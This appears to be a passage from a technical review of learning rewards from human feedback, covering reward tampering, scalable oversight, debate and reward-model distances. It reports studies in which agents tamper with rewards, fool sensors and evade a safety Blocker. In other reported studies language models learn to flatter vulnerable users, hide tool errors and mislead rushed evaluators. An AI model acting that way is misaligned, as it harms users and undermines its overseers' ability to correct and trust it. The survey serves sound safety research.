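The counterfactual agent does well partly because the experiment gives it the answer the mother would have given. A real agent would have to predict how people would have answered without its influence, and its engineers would have to choose a harmless default policy as the basis for that prediction.

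### Treating feedback as evidence about a fixed goal

The calculation that made the fair question worth more than the leading one treats an answer as evidence about a wish the owner already has. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds a theory on this idea. It describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward is determined by θ, a number or set of numbers that the person knows and the robot has to infer from what the person does.

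Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In one example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The person makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

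A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. A person who wants to teach the robot makes one of each, worth 1. If the robot interprets this as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

A robot in this game gains nothing by talking the person into a different answer, because θ stays the same and the answer would only become less informative. This protection depends on θ being fixed and on the robot having an accurate model of how people's behaviour depends on θ. If the robot wrongly believes that people answer leading questions truthfully, it has no incentive to mislead the owner but will still tidy the house when the owner wants the roof repaired. It also cannot discover this error by comparing answers with θ,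 because it never observes θ.

The game is hard to solve except in small problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that reduces the computation exponentially and no longer requires the person to act perfectly rationally. The engineer still has to supply a model of how the person acts.

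### Protecting a reward that people update live

An agent might also interfere with its reward function directly, or avoid having it corrected. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent's best policy is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything.

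One remedy is to judge plans by the reward function in force now. An ordinary agent at time k adds up R(sₜ; θₜ), where sₜ is the state at a later time t and θₜ is the reward function at that time. The redesigned agent adds up R(sₜ; θₖ), so it gains nothing directly from a future reward function that scores everything highly. What it does next depends on how it predicts its own later actions:

- If it takes into account that a new reward would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect its current reward. In the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks.
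- If it plans as though its current reward would always guide it, it has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. In the grid, it passes the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

Engineers who want people to keep correcting the agent need the design in which it ignores future changes to its reward function. But such an agent does nothing to guard the reward function against accidents, and it cannot prepare for corrections it could have foreseen. The design also assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, which is false if people can read the function and treat the agent differently as a result.

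Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that fool their sensors, for instance by taping a picture of a diamond to the camera. Their main remedy is to base the reward on what the agent itself believes about the diamonds, so that a picture it knows to be fake earns no reward. To do this, engineers would have to interpret those beliefs accurately.

Two further proposals change what the agent can gain from influencing someone:

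- *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) has the person judge a separately chosen action, which may differ from the one the agent takes. If the agent does something that puts the person in a generous mood, the good rating then goes to whichever action the person was asked about.
- *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) removes the incentive to control "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, for which it is hard to say what the agent should aim at. The agent may still affect them by accident.

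### Limiting how far ahead the agent plans

When an agent steers feedback, for example by asking a leading question, it often does so to get more reward later. An agent that ignores later rewards, as TAMER agents do, has no reason to do this, but it also has no reason to make useful plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore has an overseer look ahead for the agent. At each step the agent maximises its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this score on what happens afterwards, because the agent could then again be rewarded for a plan that nobody understood.

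In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could pass easily. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept aside. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code was much better.

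Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot prevent reward hacking that takes a single step, such as flattering a user who rates each reply, and that the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer who gives the approval score. It will also miss excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For this reason, they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

A short horizon can even encourage some kinds of influence. Clickbait gets attention immediately but makes people trust the system less, and an agent that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss of trust. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

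### When people's values really change

Carroll and colleagues also have a more basic objection. Treating feedback as evidence of a person's goal works only if that goal is fixed, but people's values change, partly because of the systems they use.

In their central example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user who doesn't want them. The system loses 100 points of reward the first time it does this, but the user becomes a believer and gives it 100 points for each theory after that. Influencing the user therefore produces a net gain from the third step onward. The original user would want the system never to show such material, while the believer would want it always to do so. Both preferences are sincere, and even perfect knowledge of them would not settle which one the system should serve.

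They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment, as in TAMER and many recommender systems | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end, as in ordinary training on comparisons | Ignores what they wanted before the agent influenced them |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
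| The person's at each moment, with a one-step horizon | Allows clickbait and limits what the agent can do |
| The judgement they would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping them improve on it |
| The person's at each moment, but the agent may not change how their views develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| One version of the person that the engineer considers correct | The engineer must decide which |
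| Every possible version, each of which must find the agent no worse than its absence | Often permits only doing nothing |

The examples are deliberately simple and show only that each rule can fail, not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose values are changing, even without having solved this problem. Still, the argument limits what engineers can expect from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They can use it for wishes that are stable during a task, such as where the dishes go. For a tutor or companion that talks to someone for years, they have to decide which changes in that person are acceptable, and they should state that decision openly.

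### Language models that learn to manipulate users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the users giving feedback can be influenced. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations with users played by other language models.

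| Conversation | What the simulated users liked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip, with a broken booking tool | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a first harmful act, such as starting to smoke | The pleasant short-term effects of doing it | To leave out the risks |
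| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model rarely showed it outside the advice conversations. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All the conversations were one or two turns long, so this kind of influence doesn't require long-range planning.

In these tests every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly independent-minded users, who gave good ratings for good advice, and a minority who were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and gave good ratings for encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while it advised everyone else properly.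 This policy earns the most reward because it pleases both groups. The model also targeted the minority when the descriptions did not say outright that these users were gullible.

Several obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it stopped the lies about successful bookings and left the model discouraging people from travelling, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none when 2 percent of users were susceptible.

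Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, and the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Someone who checked the reasoning for openly hostile intentions would usually have found none.

The experiments establish that training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it. They don't show how many real users would reward it, because testing this on vulnerable people would be unethical. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is at least consistent with the milder forms of manipulation.

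### Later experiments and attempted fixes

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were susceptible. For each model, Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmful its replies were to susceptible users than to the rest.

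Larger models had a smaller gap in therapy conversations, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap. In advice and political conversations, larger models had a larger gap, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. To explain this, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. But they got results close to those for therapy only when they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem better both at heeding an explicit reason for caution and at noticing from someone's tone that they want approval.

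Safety training reduced harm. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models. But neither the models' behaviour before training nor most safety benchmarks reliably predicted which models would become harmful. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark, which predicted this well, but only in the advice setting. These correlations come from only 11 models in a few families, so they are suggestive at best for today's much larger systems.

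Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* that hiding users' traits from the model to prevent targeting spreads the problem to all users. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to comfort simulated users, with the users' emotional reactions as the reward, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster at fault in half of them.

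The original model told 34 percent of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. This share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training, depending on which model judged the replies, and did not change when there were none. The trained models could still distinguish the two groups of posts as well as before, but they sided with people in both groups more often. Explicitly asking for honesty reduced the rise for people at fault only from 13 points to 11.

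When the users' goals were visible during training, the model tailored its answers to those goals instead. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others who were at fault. Penalizing undeserved reassurance worked in some training runs but not others. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest controlling the mix of users, for example by adding some who reward being challenged, but they did not test this.

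According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most ways of training models not to manipulate people have had mixed success or require cumbersome evaluations. Rewarding models for true statements can lead to subtler deception, and monitoring requires a definition of manipulation, but there is no agreed definition.

### What to log

An engineer can look for influence without settling that definition, by recording what the agent does to people's answers and comparing it with what would have happened otherwise:

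| Record | Compare with | Sign of influence |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording of each question, and the answer | Answers to a fixed, neutral wording used in a random sample of cases | The agent's wording favours rewards that are easy to earn |
| Every chance to ask for feedback, including those the agent passed up | How often it asked earlier in training | It stops asking when the answer could lower its reward |
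| Each change to the reward function, who made it, and what the agent did just before | Changes after other actions | Certain actions regularly come before changes that raise its reward |
| Tool results, alongside what the agent told the user | Each other | Errors that the user never hears about |
| Harm scores for replies, by type of user | Other users, and the model before training | A growing gap, or a rise for everyone |
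| Users' stated views and goals over time | A random group with an older version or no agent | Views that shift only among people who use the new agent |
| The mix of users, and the conversations that filters removed | Earlier rounds | More validation-seekers, or a new tactic that replaces the filtered one |

The random comparisons provide the strongest evidence because they separate the agent's influence from ordinary changes of mind. In the household example, 100 answers to each wording would be plenty to detect a shift from 50 to 90 percent. Detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent would take about 1,600 answers to each, so small effects will go unnoticed in products with few users. A shift in views isn't necessarily bad, since a good tutor also changes what students think. People who have stopped using the agent can help judge whether they welcome the change.

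Engineers should compute the harm scores from the conversations used in training, since Williams and colleagues found that general benchmarks missed the problem. A small random sample can miss it too. If a model misbehaves with only 2 percent of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13 percent chance of including none of those users, so auditors should deliberately sample people who seem dependent, isolated or eager for approval. The labels that identify these people are sensitive, and a model would need them to target these people, so the labels should stay in the audit system, where the agent can't access them.

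## Supervising an agent that acts faster than people can judge

Audits and comparisons take human time, and a language model can write far faster than anyone can read. If a person needs two minutes to judge an answer, judging a million answers takes about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work. Judging 20,000 takes about 670 hours, which four people could do in a month. At the same rate, the online method Asghari and colleagues used to replace 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000 would save about 6,000 hours. Judging a change to a large program takes far longer than two minutes, and a person supervising a robot that is about to drop a bowl has only a moment to stop it.

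### Too many, too quick or too hard

People can fall behind an agent in three ways:

- **Too many outputs.** A household agent sorts 100,000 family photographs. Its owner could judge any one of its choices but can't look at them all.
- **Actions too quick to stop.** The agent drops a bowl. The owner sees the mistake immediately, but the bowl is already broken.
- **Work too hard to assess.** The agent rewires the fuse box. The owner can inspect it all afternoon and still not know whether it is safe.

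Researchers often use one term, "scalable oversight", for these problems. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Because the term can also refer to checking a large number of outputs, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses "amplified oversight" when the problem is difficulty rather than volume.

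Having more actions to judge makes each judgement harder, because people have less time for each one and so notice less. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, argues that people could eventually understand most of an AI system's actions if they spent long enough on each, but that no project can spend that long on every action. Shlegeris also distinguishes between having too few judgements and getting them too late. Late judgements leave agents waiting for approval and make online training less effective.

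### A learned stand-in for the person

When an agent acts too often for people to judge every action, they usually judge a sample, and a reward model trained on those judgments scores the rest. GUIDE took this furthest, with a reward model that replaced the person completely after ten minutes.

The stand-in becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the sample, and it can miss rare failures. If one output in 100,000 is dangerous, a million outputs contain about ten dangerous ones, and a random sample of 20,000 has an 82 percent chance of including none of them. The stand-in also learns the judges' mistakes.

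### Blocking bad actions in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used a stand-in to stop bad actions before they happened. They wanted an agent to learn an Atari game without making a single catastrophic mistake:

1. For about 4.5 hours, the game runs slowly while a person watches every frame. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
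2. A neural network called the Blocker learns to predict when the person would intervene. The researchers set it to block some harmless actions so that it would miss as few bad ones as possible.
3. The Blocker takes over, and the game runs at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
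| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Large penalties without blocking reduced this number, but the catastrophes never stopped. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game sometimes gave a catastrophic action a probability as high as 0.3. The agent's attempts at catastrophic actions became rarer only when Saunders and colleagues switched off learning, so they concluded that it kept forgetting the penalties. The Blocker therefore has to stay on permanently.

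Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat part of the first level, where it could score more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed this because the position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20 but did not eliminate them.

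Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The agent was new and attempted a catastrophe about every 166 observations. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. Starting with such an agent would have required 0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120, or about 110 days of watching around the clock. A well-behaved agent is harder to build a safeguard for because the person rarely sees the mistakes that the safeguard must recognise. For the more complex game Montezuma's Revenge, the estimated time was at least a year.

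They suggested having agents seek out catastrophes early in training, and calling a person only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. In some tasks, the software could also hold back an unfamiliar action until someone has reviewed it. But a person must be able to keep up during the first stage, which rules out inherently fast tasks. The experiments were also easy in one respect, because changing the action at the last moment could prevent every catastrophe they chose.

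### Written feedback from an expert

When good judgements are expensive, engineers can try to learn more from each one. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, replaced bare scores with written criticism in a repeating cycle:

1. Train the policy on the scores of a proxy, a language model that grades its work.
2. Stop when the expert's scores begin to fall.
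3. Have the expert write critiques of the policy's latest work and score it.
4. Update the proxy with this feedback and continue training.

A stronger language model served as the expert. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged those. Both proxies were based on the same model as the policy, so they were much weaker judges than the expert.

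Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton measured the other methods by the share of this gain that each recovered. For example, a method that raised the story score by 31 points would recover about 80 percent.

| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
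| Updated by rewriting its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Updated by fine-tuning on the expert's critiques and scores | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The expert model rewrote the instructions by comparing its own grading of ten examples with the proxy's and writing a rubric, a list of criteria with directions for scoring each. The software produced 10 or 20 rubrics at a time and kept the three that agreed best with the expert. It then trained the policy, stopping every 50 steps to check for over-optimisation with 100 new expert judgements. Most of the expert's effort went into these checks and choosing rubrics. Later rubrics added little for stories, and for research plans the procedure did no better than the original instructions.

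Fine-tuning trained the proxy to write critiques like the expert's and then give a score. These proxies were harder to exploit, and Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals rather than waiting for over-optimisation. For stories, the version that used the fewest expert judgements started with 3,000 and added 1,500 per round. Starting with far fewer is risky, because a small amount of fine-tuning at first made the proxy agree less with the expert.

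Another proxy learned only to predict the expert's score. It had as much data as the most expensive fine-tuned version, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. Each update brought the proxy's scores back in line with the expert's on current stories, but the agreement fell rapidly as the policy changed.

A score alone has too many possible explanations. If a story gets 40 out of 100, the proxy may attribute this to its length, vocabulary or subject. If the expert writes that the ending contradicts the opening, the proxy can learn to look for contradictions in other stories too. In support of this explanation, a proxy that learned from critiques without scores also recovered about 80 percent of the gain, as much as one that learned from both with the same amount of data. But some of the advantage of these two proxies may come from reasoning in writing before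 giving a score, which the score-only proxy could not do.

The later proxies also worked on a new policy. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original Qwen model, proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the first-round proxy, which was based only on the original model's stories, did not. This is more encouraging than the result from Atari games, where agents trained on a frozen reward model learned to exploit it. However, choosing outputs on which the proxy was uncertain or disagreed with the expert produced no better rubrics than choosing them at random.

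Direct training on stories used roughly 150,000 expert judgements. At 15 minutes per critique, a human expert would need 37,500 hours to make that many. A twentieth as many would take about 1,900 hours, or a year's work for one person.

The savings may be smaller with real experts, who get tired and change their standards. As in Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the simulated judge also graded the final results. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They deliberately studied work that the expert could judge well, so their experiment tests supervision when there are too many outputs to judge, but not when the expert is wrong.

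### Judges who run out of time

When judges can't check an answer properly, training may favour answers that only look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with a language model arguing for one of the answers. They gave ten students ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and let them run their own tests.

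| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' outputs, although correctness barely improved. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. In the programming task, their code was harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

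Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in how these models had been trained. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could only score arguments on how plausible they sounded. The policy was given so little of the passage that, in about 87 percent of cases, it could not have determined the answer either. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model's limited access was intentional, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage.

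Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model as the policy. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

The human results show that people who have only a few minutes to judge an answer can be misled more often by a model trained on a reward that doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. These results are poor evidence that ordinary training has such a large effect, because if the reward model can check an answer against the passage, giving the correct answer may be the easiest way for the policy to earn reward.

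### Longer tasks and fewer judgements

Agents now take on jobs that take much longer to review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November update that the best models can complete tasks about a working week long, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

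If reviewing such a task takes four hours, the 670 hours spent on 20,000 quick judgements would cover only about 170 reviews. The rarer feedback may be clearer, as Jackson and colleagues at Cursor expect, but only if users can tell whether a finished result is good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

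People were already intervening less by early 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its programming agent, Claude Code, usually worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but that its longest uninterrupted stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In data from other companies' agents, humans were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones.

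People can stop approving each of an agent's actions and still pay attention to it. Experienced users of Claude Code let it work without approving each action in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, so it would be a mistake for a training method to count every uninterrupted action as approved.

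### AI help for human judges

If people can't assess the work alone, another AI system may be able to help. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of human raters. Using the human vote only for the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident raised accuracy to 89.3 percent. Showing those raters the evidence the fact-checker had found raised it to 91.3 percent.

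The evidence helped raters only when they saw it without the fact-checker's conclusion. When they also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the fact-checker too much. Once raters had practised, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that included verdicts began to make their ratings worse.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had less success with a wider range of tasks, such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Without help, groups of three raters were right 62.5 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3 percent. The raters and Claude made different mistakes, so always choosing whichever was right would have given 78 percent. None of the methods for choosing between them came close to that figure. Even the best rule for each combination of task, model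 and confidence measure was on average 0.3 points worse than the better of the two alone.

Some raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but on questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. Another kind of help, which divided each task into smaller parts, had almost the same effect. Raters with help also recognised fewer unsafe plans. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences. If it did, training on assisted judgements would be dangerous, because people would approve more of the AI's mistakes and the reward model would learn to reward them.

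How the help is presented probably explains part of the difference between these experiments, since the successful version in Jain and colleagues' study proposed no answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) supports this. People had to choose which law some online content broke, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, their odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times higher with "evaluative" help, which presents evidence for and against the options, than with conventional explanations. That would raise a 20 percent chance of being right to about 73 percent. Help can also succeed on routine work that people can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers of court cases were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an assistant.

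Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about unfamiliar science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers made sure that about half of the participants held a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, participants were wrong more than 40 percent of the time with only two answers to choose from, so one person's verdict would be a very noisy reward. A weighted vote of several people raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

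Debate was less dependable with AI judges. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training a model through debate produced less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. But Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

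### Which gaps continuous feedback can close

Continuous feedback helps most when an agent produces more outputs than people can judge. If people keep correcting a reward model on a few thousand current outputs, it can score a million, provided they can judge that sample correctly. They must search separately for failures too rare to appear in the sample.

Continuous human feedback cannot keep up with an agent that acts faster than people can judge, because a judgement that arrives after a payment has gone through can only influence the next payment. Stopping the first one requires either software as fast as the agent, such as a blocker, or a rule that makes the agent wait for approval. Waiting may be practical if it applies only to actions that nobody can undo, which Anthropic estimated made up 0.8 percent of actions by its customers' agents in early 2026. At that rate, a million actions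 would include 8,000 that need approval, which would take about 270 hours at two minutes each. Continuous feedback can still help by keeping a blocker up to date as the agent finds new ways around it.

It also does not close the gap in difficulty on its own, because more judgements do not remove mistakes that the judges share. To avoid those mistakes, people need better evidence, tests they can run or more time. With 670 hours of judging time, an engineer could collect 1,300 half-hour judgements instead of 20,000 two-minute ones. Written feedback makes fewer, longer judgements more attractive, but at half an hour each, a twentieth of the number of judgements used in Ye and Benton's direct training on stories would still take about 3,750 hours.

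## Testing whether the learned reward is reliable and natural

Someone has to check the learned reward function, however the engineer spent the judging time. The quickest check takes minutes, and the most demanding requires training another agent from scratch.

| Test | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out judgements | Some comparisons kept out of training | Errors about behaviour that rarely appears in the data |
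| Agreement among people | Second judgements of the same pairs | Mistakes that people share |
| Distance from a trusted reward | A trusted reward and knowledge of the environment | Anything the trusted reward leaves out |
| Behaviour after optimisation | A training run and new human judgements | Errors that this agent did not exploit |
| A fresh agent trained on the finished reward | Another training run and more judgements | Errors that only a stronger agent or a new environment would expose |

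### Agreement with held-out judgements

Engineers usually set aside some comparisons before fitting the reward model, then count how often it gives the higher score to the option the person chose. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that good results on this test guarantee little, because they show that the reward is accurate for the kind of behaviour in the data, and optimising the reward changes that behaviour.

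Suppose a kitchen robot can wash the dirty plates, leave them on the table or hide them in a cupboard. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, respectively. The reward model gives the correct rewards for washing the plates and leaving them on the table, but gives hiding them a reward of 2. Before training, the robot washes the plates 60 percent of the time, leaves them on the table 39.9 percent of the time and hides them 0.1 percent of the time.

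If people compare pairs of different actions by this robot and never make a mistake, the reward model's rankings match theirs 99.6 percent of the time. With only 200 held-out comparisons, there is a 43 percent chance that none includes hiding, in which case the model scores 100 percent.

How often the trained robot hides the plates depends on how hard the engineer optimises. It hides them 0.4 percent of the time with a KL penalty of strength 1, and 97 percent with a weaker penalty of 0.1. The held-out score is the same in both cases, and a larger test set of the same kind would not change it much.

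### Agreement among people

A score of 75 percent may be close to the best possible, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. Suppose everyone has the same view of each pair but presses the wrong button 15 percent of the time. Two people then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 percent of pairs. A perfect reward model would agree with any one person on 85 percent. In this case, a reward model can exceed the agreement between two people, which engineers often treat as the ceiling.

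Disagreement can also come from real differences in taste. If 85 percent of people always prefer long answers and 15 percent always prefer short ones, two people chosen at random also agree 74.5 percent of the time. The engineer can tell the two cases apart by asking the same people the same questions again. Careless raters will often contradict their earlier answers, while people with different tastes will repeat them.

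High agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, as with the labellers who consistently liked summaries that copied the original text.

### Distance between reward functions

If engineers have a reward function they trust, they can compare the learned one with it directly, without training anything. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes the difference large but leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for washing the plates differ by only 0.02 but encourage opposite behaviour.

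*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that avoids these problems. It first removes potential-based shaping, the kind of extra reward that cannot change the best policy. Then it calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 if the rewards are equivalent, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a variant called DARD, which also accounts for how the environment responds to actions.

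Skalse and colleagues' own family of distances, STARC, follows three steps:

1. Replace each reward with its expected value over the possible next states, minus V(s) plus γV(s′). Here V is the expected return under some fixed policy, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. This removes shaping, along with differences that average out over chance events.
2. Divide by the overall size of the rewards, so that their scale doesn't matter.
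3. Measure the distance between the results.

*STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions* proves that a small STARC distance between the learned and true rewards limits how badly a policy can do under the true reward when it improves under the learned one. A large distance implies that some such policy does badly. Under the paper's definition of doing badly, EPIC guarantees neither. In the paper's experiments, STARC distances tracked the worst case more closely than EPIC or DARD did.

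In the kitchen example, the distance between the true and learned rewards is 0.87 if all three actions count equally, which is larger than the distance between two unrelated rewards. If each action is instead weighted by how often the untrained robot takes it, the distance falls to 0.10. A distance therefore reveals an error about rare behaviour only if the calculation gives that behaviour enough weight. In a large environment, engineers can sample only a small share of the possible transitions between states. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses this problem.

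The bigger limitation is that nobody can write down the true reward for "a good answer" or "a tidy home". Outside simulations, engineers can use distances to compare two learned rewards, such as those from successive rounds of feedback or from two groups of people. The distance measures how much the rewards differ, but not which one is better.

### How well benchmark scores predict behaviour

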